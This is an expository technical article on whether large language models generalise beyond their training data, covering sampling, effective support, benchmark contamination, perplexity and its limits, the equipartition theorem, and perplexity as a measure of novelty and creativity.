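# Out-of-distribution generalisation in large language models: can rare results be assembled from learned patterns?

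## What a language model learns and what lies outside its training data

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can answer questions, write programs and attempt mathematical proofs. Out-of-distribution generalisation is correct performance on inputs or tasks that are absent from the training text or very rare in it. Researchers disagree about how much language models can do this. Some think a model can only return variations on its training text, while others think it can combine familiar pieces into correct results that no contributor to that text wrote down or was likely to write. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because "outside the training data" has several meanings and a model may handle one kind of novelty but fail at another.

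### From tokens to whole texts

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far (the context), it computes a probability for every token that could come next, including a special symbol that ends the text. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, take this collection of next-token probabilities as the informal definition of a language model. The product rule turns them into a probability for a whole text:

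P(y₁ y₂ … y_T) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁) × P(end | y₁ … y_T)

If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of one half, which is high, the whole answer has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Any particular long text is improbable, even a dull one, so an exact string can have a tiny probability without being novel or strange.

Inside the network, the context becomes a representation, a vector of numbers that encodes it. The network compares this vector with a vector for each vocabulary entry, and each comparison yields a score sᵢ, or logit. A function named the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

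P(token i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

τ is the temperature. As it approaches zero, all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, and as it grows, the tokens become closer to equally likely. If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and −5, the third has a probability of about 0.07% at temperature 1 and about 1.8% at temperature 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes rare continuations much more common, both good and bad.

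According to lecture slides from Stanford University, a program generates text by computing the next-token probabilities, drawing a token from them (sampling), appending it to the context and repeating. The resulting text depends on how the program chooses each token. In an example from a University of Washington lecture, the text begins "The city of Paris is". Always choosing the most likely token gives "the capital of France", while sampling from the full distribution can give "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold, say, 90% of the probability, gives a remark about the city's architecture.

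Training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the tokens that occur in the training text. The penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A lookup table of phrase counts could do some of this, but a neural network also shares representations between contexts. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives the example of a network learning that "home" may appear where the training text had only "house". The model's distribution over texts therefore always differs from the frequencies in its training data, and generalisation depends on how the two differ.

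Training on text prediction produces a base model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the openly documented Olmo models are built in stages: pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to long contexts, followed by fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and an algorithm makes answers like the rewarded ones more probable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, using simple rules to reward correct answers (a matching result, or code that runs properly) and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read, so its developers added fine-tuning stages to fix these problems.

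Such models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A cue as simple as "Let's think step by step" can prompt a model to do this. Under the product rule, each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, including those of the reasoning. An answer that is improbable straight after the question may therefore be quite probable after ten correct intermediate lines.

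### Four ways to differ from the training data

A model's training data can be regarded as a sample from a probability distribution over texts, called the training distribution. An input or task is out of distribution (OOD) if it is absent from this distribution or very rare in it. By this definition, almost any long prompt is OOD as an exact string, because nobody has written that string before. The definition is useful only when applied to a particular feature of the input, such as its vocabulary, its length or the operations it requires. An input is OOD with respect to that feature if the training distribution gives very little probability to texts that share it.

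In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) offer a more formal measure for whole collections of tasks, the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They then show that the expected loss on the test distribution is at most the average training loss, plus 2B times this distance, plus a term for sampling error, where B is the largest possible loss.

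Zhao and colleagues hold that the distance between the distributions governs whether chain-of-thought reasoning works, but that claim has to rest on their experiments because the bound does not establish it. Once the distance reaches one half, the middle term alone equals the maximum loss, so the inequality no longer restricts anything. The bound is also an upper limit, so a large distance permits failure without implying it. Finally, total variation does not distinguish trivial changes from deep ones. If every test question opened with a symbol that never occurred in training, the distance would be 1, even if the rest of each question was easy and had appeared in training. It therefore helps to sort differences by kind as well as by size.

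The simplest kind of out-of-distribution input has unfamiliar content, meaning words, symbols, facts or formats that the training text lacked. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on esoteric programming languages and compares the results with performance in mainstream languages, which it treats as in-distribution.

An unfamiliar combination is made of familiar parts, which researchers call primitives, such as words, facts, rules or skills that the model has learned separately. Zhao and colleagues build a small example from two operations on strings of letters. Rotation moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shift moves the letters one position to the left, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Suppose a model trains on rotation followed by rotation, rotation followed by shift, and shift followed by rotation. A request for two shifts in a row (PLEAP) is then a new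 combination of known operations. If the training data had contained only double rotations, the same request would involve unfamiliar content, because the shift itself would be new. Whether a request is a new combination therefore depends on the training data, and one cannot tell from the request alone.

Problems that are only longer or deeper than the training examples use the same parts and rules. For example, a model trained on sums of numbers with up to twenty digits might have to add two forty-digit numbers, which takes the same carrying procedure applied more times. Length can refer to the text of the problem or to the number of reasoning steps, and Zhao and colleagues vary both.

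A missing concept is harder to identify. Suppose a corpus of arithmetic never includes subtracting a larger number from a smaller one. It contains no numbers below zero, so the answer to "3 minus 5" can't be found in it or produced by rearranging its contents. But if the corpus also discusses debts, someone might assemble the negative numbers from debts and subtraction, and it is then unclear whether the concept was missing or only unassembled. The line between a new combination and a new concept depends on what one counts as a primitive, and much of the later argument depends on where one draws it.

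Real tasks often differ from the training data in several of these respects at once. An original proof may be long, combine lemmas in a new way, and introduce its own definition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the target distribution of a deployed language model includes goals and ways of interacting as well as texts. So the statement that a model "fails out of distribution" is nearly uninformative unless it specifies how the task differs from the training data.

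### What a model can produce, in principle and in practice

Asking which texts a model can produce at all might avoid these distinctions. The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero, so a model could not produce a text outside the support of its distribution.

The criterion is useless for language models because they give every possible text some probability. The exponential function is positive for every finite score, so a softmax probability is zero only if the score is minus infinity, as Cotterell and colleagues point out. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so it is positive too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and the model's support contains all of them, including a correct proof, the same proof with a fatal error, and random strings of words.

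Training favours giving every token some probability, because the loss would be infinite if a token with zero probability occurred. Hewitt and colleagues therefore idealise a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution, which gives every token a little probability. A sentence's probability of 10⁻⁸⁰ may come entirely from the smoothing, in which case it is not evidence that the model has learned anything relevant to the sentence.

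One exception comes from the sampling procedure. Nucleus sampling and similar methods set the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero, which makes some texts unreachable. For example, when a document opens with "Donald", GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next token, so nucleus sampling with a 95% cut-off removes every other continuation. The same network can still produce the excluded texts under a different sampling rule, so this limit is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

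Effective support size is a better measure because it counts only outcomes with appreciable probability. Wang (2026), in *Optimal Support Size Testing*, defines the ε-effective support size of a distribution as the smallest number k such that some distribution with only k possible outcomes lies within total variation distance ε of it. *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity* (2022) describes it more simply as the number of outcomes left after removing the least likely ones, with a total probability of ε. For example, if a model gives one answer a probability of 0.90 and another 0.09, and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over a million others, its support has 1,000,002 members, but its effective support size at ε = 0.01 is 2.

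This definition needs adjusting for rare correct results, since they would fall within the discarded ε. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) ties effective support to a number of samples. The chance of at least one correct response in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the probability that a single sampled response to a question is correct, summed over all the ways of writing a correct response. If s is one in a thousand, the chance is about 1% with ten samples and 63% with a thousand. If s is one in a billion, the chance with ten thousand samples is about one in a hundred thousand. In this sense, a model's effective support is the set of outputs it produces within a feasible number of samples.

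A proof has a vast number of acceptable wordings. Each has a negligible probability, but their combined probability may be high enough for a model to produce one of them easily. The relevant quantity is therefore the probability of the result, summed over every string that expresses it.

Effective support depends on the budget, and that is a feature of the real situation that formal support conceals. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, a small model before reinforcement learning answered 4% of the questions in a leg-counting task correctly with a single attempt. Given 1,024 attempts per question, it found a correct answer at least once for 40% of them. (Someone or something must still pick out the correct attempt, which is the job of a verifier, a procedure that tells correct candidates from incorrect ones.)

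The distinction between formal and effective support clarifies a dispute about reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) claims that all the reasoning paths of models trained this way are already present in their base models. This is trivially true of formal support, which includes every text. The paper tests a stronger claim by counting the problems that a model solves within k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains beyond the base model at 256 attempts, and describes that figure as an empirical proxy for the boundary. Both positions concern effective support and could change with more attempts.

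### Why the boundary is hard to locate

Applying even exact definitions requires knowing what the training text contained, which outsiders do not know for most leading models. *LUNA* (2023) observed that the training data of language models were often inaccessible or too large to explore. The Olmo project is an exception because its team published the full training data for an earlier generation of models along with *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Language also lacks a natural model of its own distribution against which to measure a shift, as *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, includes "assumed shift" among its types of shift, for studies that fit none of the standard statistical types.

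Test questions written after the training data ends are new strings, but they may not be out-of-distribution (OOD). *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used product reviews and medical diagnoses from after 2021 and conceded that they might not be OOD at all, because both kinds of text are common on the internet.

The most serious difficulty is contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. Developers search for verbatim copies and delete them, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can remain. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured how common semantic duplicates are in the open corpus of Olmo 3. Semantic duplicates are training items that differ from a test item in wording but suffice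 to teach its solution. The team searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, using vector similarity to find candidate pairs and another language model to judge them.

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard decontamination method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They call their prevalence figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the corpus and their judge missed many real duplicates. I think the figures could also be too high, because the judge accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that human annotators rejected. With hundreds of candidates per problem, even a small error rate can make a problem with no duplicates appear to have one. A second check by a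 stronger model reduces this risk. The MBPP figure is unsurprising, because the set includes common tasks such as flattening a nested list.

One study estimated that about 4 training items in 10,000 are semantic duplicates of test items. Training models on synthetic duplicates at that rate raised scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by 10 to 11 percentage points on items with no duplicate in the training data. In related experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks, though the comparison for MuSR is weak because the model scored close to chance on the control test throughout. A higher score on unseen questions can therefore reflect training on closely related ones, which is a much narrower kind of generalisation than the score suggests.

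Researchers have responded by giving up either realism or certainty about what is new to the model. Because a truly out-of-distribution dataset is hard to define for a model with massive pretraining, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typos, and then introduced typos. Zhao and colleagues also trained models from scratch on their letter puzzles. In such experiments we know almost exactly what is new, but the models have learned very little, so their failure to combine two operations may reflect how few basic operations they know. Large models know many more, but we can rarely be sure that a result was new to them.

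The question is whether a language model can combine primitives it has learned to produce, in a feasible number of attempts, a correct result that its training text made very improbable. Such a result is absent from the text or very rare in it, even in paraphrase, but the text did supply the words, facts, rules and skills that the result needs. The number of attempts must be feasible because unlimited random draws would eventually produce any result.

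## What perplexity measures

Perplexity is the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. It can be low even when the text is extremely improbable, or high when the text is more probable, so a result that the training text made very improbable does not necessarily have a high perplexity.

### An average per token

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it in its context:

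sₜ = −log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token that the model regards as certain has a surprisal of zero, and rarer tokens have higher values. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, their surprisals add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text. Perplexity divides this total by the number of tokens, N, and then undoes the logarithm:

s₁ + … + s_N = −log P(y₁ … y_N)

perplexity = exp[(s₁ + … + s_N)/N] = P(y₁ … y_N)^(−1/N)

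With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits and 2 replaces e in the second formula, but the perplexity is the same. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that a model with a perplexity of k is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely tokens.

A text's perplexity depends on the model and on how the model divides the text into tokens. Two models can give a paragraph the same total probability, say e⁻³⁰⁰, but different perplexities. If one splits the paragraph into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their perplexities are e³ and e², or about 20 and 7.

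Perplexity depends just as much on the context. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had the open model Pythia-6.9B continue short quotations from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects. They picked out runs of six tokens in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. In context, such a run has a perplexity of at most 1.11. Without the preceding text, the runs from the genetics prompts had a perplexity of about 8.5. Similarly, a line of a proof may have a high perplexity on its own but a low one after the lemmas that lead up to it.

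### Rare texts with low perplexity

Compare a long text made of predictable tokens with a short text made of surprising ones:

| | 1,000 tokens at 0.9 each | 10 tokens at 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 0.105 | 4.605 |
| Total surprisal | 105.4 | 46.1 |
| Total probability | about 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Perplexity | 1.11 | 100 |

The long text is more than 10²⁵ times less probable, yet its perplexity is ninety times lower. "Rare" and "high-perplexity" are therefore different properties. A higher perplexity always means a lower probability only when the texts have the same number of tokens. Both measures describe one exact string, so neither gives the rarity of a result that can be worded in many ways.

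Averaging also hides which tokens make a text improbable. If one of the thousand tokens in the long text had a probability of one in a million instead, the text would be 900,000 times less probable, but its perplexity would only rise from 1.11 to 1.13. If that token begins the only approach that solves a problem, it may be the main reason the solution is rare. This would be clear from the surprisals of individual tokens, but hardly noticeable in the perplexity of the whole solution.

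### Improbable from the question, probable after the reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can reach an answer by many routes. If x is the question, a the answer and z a chain of thought, the probability of the answer is a sum over all the chains that the model might write:

P(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(a | x, z)

Suppose a model asked to answer at once gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that a solution takes six intermediate steps, that the model writes each correct step with probability 0.5 once it has written the previous ones, and that it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98 after all six. When the model reasons first, it reaches the answer by this route with probability 0.5⁶ × 0.98, or about 1.5%, which is about once in 65 attempts rather than once in a million.

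If one of the six steps instead has a probability of one in a hundred million, the route contributes only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the answer's total probability, even though the answer is still 98% probable after the full reasoning. Writing out the reasoning helps when each step is reasonably probable given the steps before it. If every route contains a very improbable step, the answer remains improbable. Anyone who calls a conclusion improbable for a model therefore has to specify whether they mean its probability in an immediate reply, after a particular chain of thought, or summed over all chains of thought.

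A high probability after the reasoning does not show that the reasoning is sound. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, and finds that it often falls as a text grows longer. The paper attributes much of the fall to a tendency of models to narrow their choices as they write, whatever the task.

*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines P(a | x, z) directly, because some training methods use it as a reward. On two sets of exam-style questions, Kao and colleagues compared the probability of the correct answer after reasoning that ended in a right answer with its probability after reasoning that ended in a wrong one. The longer the reasoning, the closer the two probabilities became. They also derive this effect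 mathematically, but the derivation assumes that certain differences specific to each reasoning trace shrink as the trace gets longer. They base that assumption on earlier measurements, so the evidence for the effect is mainly experimental.

### The equipartition theorem

If a program repeatedly samples tokens from a model, what perplexity will the resulting text have? The answer uses entropy, which is the average surprisal to expect from a distribution p over tokens:

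H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits. About a tenth of the tosses in a long series will be tails, so the average surprisal will be close to 0.47 bits, the entropy of the coin. This is the law of large numbers applied to surprisal. *Asymptotic equipartition property for a Markov source having ambiguous alphabet* (2022) credits Claude Shannon with the proof for independent draws, and McMillan and Breiman with extending it to ergodic sources, whose long-run statistics are the same in almost every long output.

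Language models satisfy neither condition, since each token's distribution depends on all the text before it. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, avoid the problem by comparing a text with the distributions the model used to generate it. Let l_N be the average surprisal of the first N tokens, which is the logarithm of their perplexity, and let h_N be the average entropy of the N distributions the model drew them from. Their theorem is that, for any ε > 0, the probability that l_N and h_N differ by more than ε goes to zero as N grows.

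The proof uses the gap at each position, which is the token's surprisal minus the entropy of the distribution it was drawn from. Entropy is the mean surprisal, so the gap averages zero over the tokens the model might draw, whatever text came before. For any two positions, the later gap therefore averages zero whatever the earlier one was. Their product also averages zero, so the gaps are uncorrelated and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances.

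If no surprisal exceeds some bound L, each gap has a variance of at most L², and the average of N gaps has a variance of at most L²/N. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its mean, then gives

Pr(|l_N − h_N| > ε) ≤ L²/(N ε²)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as N grows. The proof does not require tokens to be independent or the statistics of the text to stay the same throughout.

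The inequality assumes a bound L, which Mudireddy and colleagues obtain by supposing that every token the model can choose has a probability above some floor. A floor of 10⁻¹⁰, for example, makes L about 33 bits. (A finite vocabulary would be enough, because p(log p)² approaches zero as p does, so very rare tokens add little to the variance.) With that value of L, the inequality is weak for texts of realistic length. For 10,000 tokens, it guarantees only that the chance of a difference of more than half a bit is below 45%.

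In practice, the two averages converge much sooner. Mudireddy and colleagues sampled texts of up to 10,240 tokens from GPT-2 and from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The average surprisal consistently differed from the average entropy by no more than two of the theory's standard deviations, even when the text became repetitive or ungrammatical. Yang and colleagues also found that the difference shrank as outputs from a Llama 3 model got longer.

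### What the typical set contains

The typical set consists of the long texts whose average surprisal is within the chosen tolerance of the average entropy. By the theorem, a text almost always belongs to this set if it is produced by plain sampling, which draws each token at random from the same distribution used to calculate the surprisals and entropies. Always choosing the most probable token can produce a text with far too little surprisal to be typical under the model's full distribution.

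The most probable text is often not typical. Mudireddy and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that has two symbols and repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Its most probable output of 1,000 symbols never switches, and has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, like the long text in the table above. A typical output switches about a hundred times and has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴¹. Sampling still gives a typical output almost every time, because there are roughly 10¹⁴¹ typical outputs and only one that never switches.

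Mudireddy and colleagues also show that the typical set's share of all grammatical texts approaches zero as length increases, provided that the model's average entropy stays a fixed amount below the maximum possible. The set can still be enormous. At an average entropy of one bit per token, there are about 10³⁰¹ typical texts of 1,000 tokens. Most grammatical texts are nonsense, so leaving out nearly all of them need not exclude many useful ones.

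The typical set may also contain new truths, because membership depends only on a text's average surprisal, not on whether the text is true or has been written before. A token with a probability of one in a million has a surprisal of about 20 bits, which adds only 0.02 bits to the average of a 1,000-token text. A correct proof with one very unlikely step can therefore be typical. Such proofs may still be very rare, since the theorem describes the set as a whole and does not give the probability of any particular kind of text within it.

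Atypical texts are also possible under the theorem, but their total probability is small. A result that appears once in a million samples could lie inside or outside the typical set. Finding it depends on repeated sampling and a way of recognising it.

The set of typical outputs also changes with the prompt and with training. A solution that is atypical after the bare question may be typical after a prompt that supplies a lemma. Yang and colleagues found that the tuning that turns base models into assistants divides the branching factor by two to five overall, and in some cases reduces it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Halving the branching factor over 100 tokens makes the effective number of outputs about 10³⁰ times smaller. Limits measured on an assistant may therefore be narrower than those of its base model.

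Mudireddy and colleagues found that an article from *Harper's Magazine* was far too surprising to be typical for Llama 3.1 8B. A text written by another language model, ChatGPT o1 Pro, was also too surprising to be typical for Llama. The test scores one exact wording, so a text can fall outside a model's typical set just because its writer has different habits of phrasing. The result therefore doesn't show that Llama could not have expressed the article's ideas.

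### How a wrong answer can have almost perfect perplexity

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero et al., ICML 2026) proves that a model can make an error despite low perplexity. The proof uses a copying task in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and has to reproduce the string.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.
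- Its position embeddings, the vectors that tell the network where each token stands, are "compact": they stay within a closed and bounded region however long the text becomes. Most methods in common use satisfy this.
- The model always outputs the more probable bit, and computes probabilities with a numerical floor, so no surprisal is infinite.
- There is an infinite string, α, whose every initial segment the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability above one half by a margin that does not shrink with length.

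The proof relies on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). For a given model and any tolerance, there is a fraction δ such that changing at most that fraction of a prompt's tokens, but not the last one, shifts the next-token probabilities by no more than that tolerance. The fraction does not depend on the prompt's length.

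Flipping one bit in a long segment of α gives a second string, β. Once the segment has more than 1/δ bits, the flipped bit is too small a fraction of the prompt to change the model's probabilities by more than the margin. The model therefore outputs α when it should copy β, and gets exactly one bit wrong. That bit may have a high surprisal, but perplexity averages it with all the others. For example, if the flipped bit has a probability of one in a million and the model is nearly certain of the remaining 9,999, the perplexity of β is about 1.0014. As the strings grow, the perplexity of β approaches that of α, which the model copies correctly. If the model is certain of α, both approach 1, the best possible value.

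Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction with strings of 0s and the same strings ending in a 1. They used a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits, and Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed while the perplexities of the two strings converged. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of the line or its turn too early.

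The theorem proves that such failures exist, but not how common they are or at what length they begin. Its last assumption, reliable copying at every length, is also demanding. But it identifies a real danger for rare results, which may depend on one detail that breaks a familiar pattern. Pasten and colleagues gave several language models a prompt of 190 zeros, then changed one random digit other than the last. In a hundred trials per model, the change never altered the next token.

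Averaging is one problem with perplexity, and its heavy penalty for confident mistakes is another. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8. Its perplexity is about 1.65. A second model is right 90% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.999. Its perplexity is about 2.0, which is worse even though the model is more accurate.

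Veličković and colleagues observed a similar effect when inputs were longer than those in training. They trained a small transformer to compute parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones) on strings of up to 16 bits, saving a version every 100 training steps. On new strings within that range, versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between the logarithm of perplexity and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities. This is one task and one small model, but it shows that perplexity can be misleading outside the training distribution even when it tracks accuracy closely within it.

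### Random strings, endless repetition and memorised text

The highest perplexities usually indicate random text. If each token comes uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the best possible predictor gives every token the same probability and has a perplexity of 50,000. A trained language model typically has a higher perplexity on such text because it assigns most of the probability to tokens that fit the context. High perplexity is therefore not evidence that a text contains an idea. A random string can also have a low perplexity if the prompt contains it and asks for a copy, as in the bitstring task.

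Sensible but unusual wording also raises perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares several continuations using a model from the Olmo family. A well-formed text that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest perplexity, while a text made up of repetitions had one of the two lowest.

Endlessly repeated text has low perplexity because a model predicts it easily. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that sentences become more probable the more often they have already appeared in the context, especially if they were probable to begin with. As the probability of the next repetition approaches 1, so does the perplexity of the growing text, whether the repeated sentence is true, false or meaningless. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces this tendency to repetition in the training data and reports that a training method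 that discourages reliance on repeated words could stop the repetition.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, encountered the same problem when they altered models' internal activations to make them write about chosen topics, such as yoga. Strong alterations made the models repeat the word "yoga" over and over. Because such text could have a low perplexity, the researchers set their perplexity results aside and relied on ratings of coherence. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case of runaway repetition by a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a programming tool, though it describes such failures as uncommon.

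Text can also have a low perplexity because the model has memorised it. Mudireddy and colleagues scored an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* with Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model gave the actual next token a probability of about 99% on average. The excerpt was therefore less surprising than a typical text. This does not contradict the equipartition theorem, which applies to text that the model samples. Mudireddy and colleagues call it practically impossible for the model to generate the excerpt word for word, because they expect sampling to diverge after about 100 tokens. That seems too strong, since at 99% per token the chance of reproducing 1,000 tokens is about one in 23,000, which is within reach of repeated sampling.

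Text that is rare in the training data can have a low perplexity, just as a famous book like *Alice in Wonderland* can. Wuhrmann and colleagues searched Pythia's training corpus for exact matches to their six-token runs. Depending on the subject, between 7.5% and 11% of the runs occurred only one to four times in the corpus, yet the model gave every token in them a probability of at least 0.9. The prompts may have raised these probabilities, because they were themselves excerpts from the corpus.

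Most of the runs (59%) had no exact match in the corpus, so low perplexity does not prove copying. This figure is probably too high, because the search tool divided text into tokens differently from Pythia and could miss real matches. Even when the corpus lacks a six-token phrase, it may express the same idea in other words.

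## Whether perplexity detects novelty

A text can be new in four senses. It may contain word sequences that a given corpus lacks. It may be statistically surprising, in that a language model gives its tokens low probabilities. Readers may judge it original. Or it may state a true result that nobody had before. A page of random words contains many unseen sequences and has very high perplexity, but it states no result and few readers would judge it original. A proof of an open conjecture states a new result but may consist almost entirely of stock phrases.

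Perplexity measures statistical surprise by definition, but researchers have not settled how well it tracks unseen wording, judged originality and true discovery. They also disagree about whether low or high perplexity is better. Some use low perplexity as a sign that a text is well written, while others use high perplexity as a sign that a scientific paper is important.

### Unseen word sequences

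The standard way to look for copying is to break a text into n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) and search for each one in the training corpus. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, did this for GPT-2 and three smaller models with the RAVEN test suite, using human text from the same sources as a baseline. The models rarely produced new short sequences. In the three trained on Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in the human text. Among sequences longer than six words, the models produced a larger share of new ones than the human writers, but GPT-2 occasionally reproduced a passage of more than 1,000 words. Sampling settings that produced more new sequences also raised the perplexity of the output, which McCoy and colleagues took as a rough sign of lower quality.

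Low perplexity is a poor test for copying, although predictable text may contain more copied sequences on average. Most of the predictable six-token runs that Wuhrmann and colleagues collected from Pythia had no exact match in its training corpus. The share without a match ranged from 33% for text about drugs to 75% for nuclear physics, probably because the corpus contains a lot of biomedical literature. When they lowered the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 on the genetics prompts, they got more than six times as many predictable runs, but the share without a match barely changed, from 64% to 67%.

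A phrase can be predictable because the context supplies it, even if it wasn't copied from the corpus. About a fifth of the runs repeated part of the prompt. The percentages are rough because Wuhrmann and colleagues counted overlapping runs. A predictable phrase of nine tokens counts four times, so a few long phrases can strongly affect the percentages.

### Originality as readers judge it

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, compared n-gram novelty with the judgement of 26 professional writers. They took 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction, each about 400 words long, and had two open models, OLMo and the larger, newer OLMo-2, each write 25 passages from summaries of the originals. The writers then rated individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if a writer found that it was original, made sense on its own and fitted its context. Together with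 a small follow-up study, this gave 8,618 ratings of 2,783 expressions.

Their measure of n-gram novelty is itself a perplexity, but they computed it from counts in the training corpus rather than with a neural network. For each word, the procedure finds the longest stretch of text immediately before it that occurs in the corpus, then calculates how often the word follows that stretch there. A high score means that the word seldom does. A trained network may still assign the phrase a high probability, as Pythia did with many word sequences that had no match in the corpus, so the results are only indirect evidence about a model's own perplexity.

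An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the score roughly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. But about 91% of the ratings in the top quarter of n-gram novelty were not "creative", and for 79% of the distinct expressions in that quarter, no writer gave a "creative" rating. Creative expressions were rare at every level of n-gram novelty, and the writers marked only about 7% of expressions as novel, so the 91% figure is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems. Stronger evidence is that a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One of them was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which consists of very common words but struck a writer as a creative way to show emotional distance.

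In the models' writing, expressions with high n-gram novelty were also more likely to make sense alone but not in the passage. Each one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered the odds that an expression fitted its context by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. Saakyan and colleagues found no such effect in the human passages. The unusual phrases in the published fiction were presumably deliberate, while many of the models' were mistakes. But the magazine's editors had selected and corrected the human passages, and nobody had done the same for the models' writing, so some of the difference may come from editing.

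In the follow-up study, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 wrote five passages each. The odds that a writer would judge an expression creative were about half as high for either model as for the human authors, close to the result for the OLMo models. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few passages, and the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.28 to 0.94 times the human odds. GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase with very high n-gram novelty that did not fit its context. Expressions from both models tended to fit their context less well as n-gram novelty rose, but neither trend was statistically significant. Saakyan and colleagues had no access to these models' training data, so they could only estimate which sequences were new.

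*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026) tested perplexity itself on whole stories. Readers rated 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Perplexity, computed with Llama-3-8B, correlated weakly and negatively with almost all of the readers' ratings, and the strongest correlation was −0.23, with how effective a story was. The Creativity Index, a score based on n-gram novelty, had a correlation of only 0.07 with rated creativity. None of the seven automatic scores tested could replace the readers' ratings.

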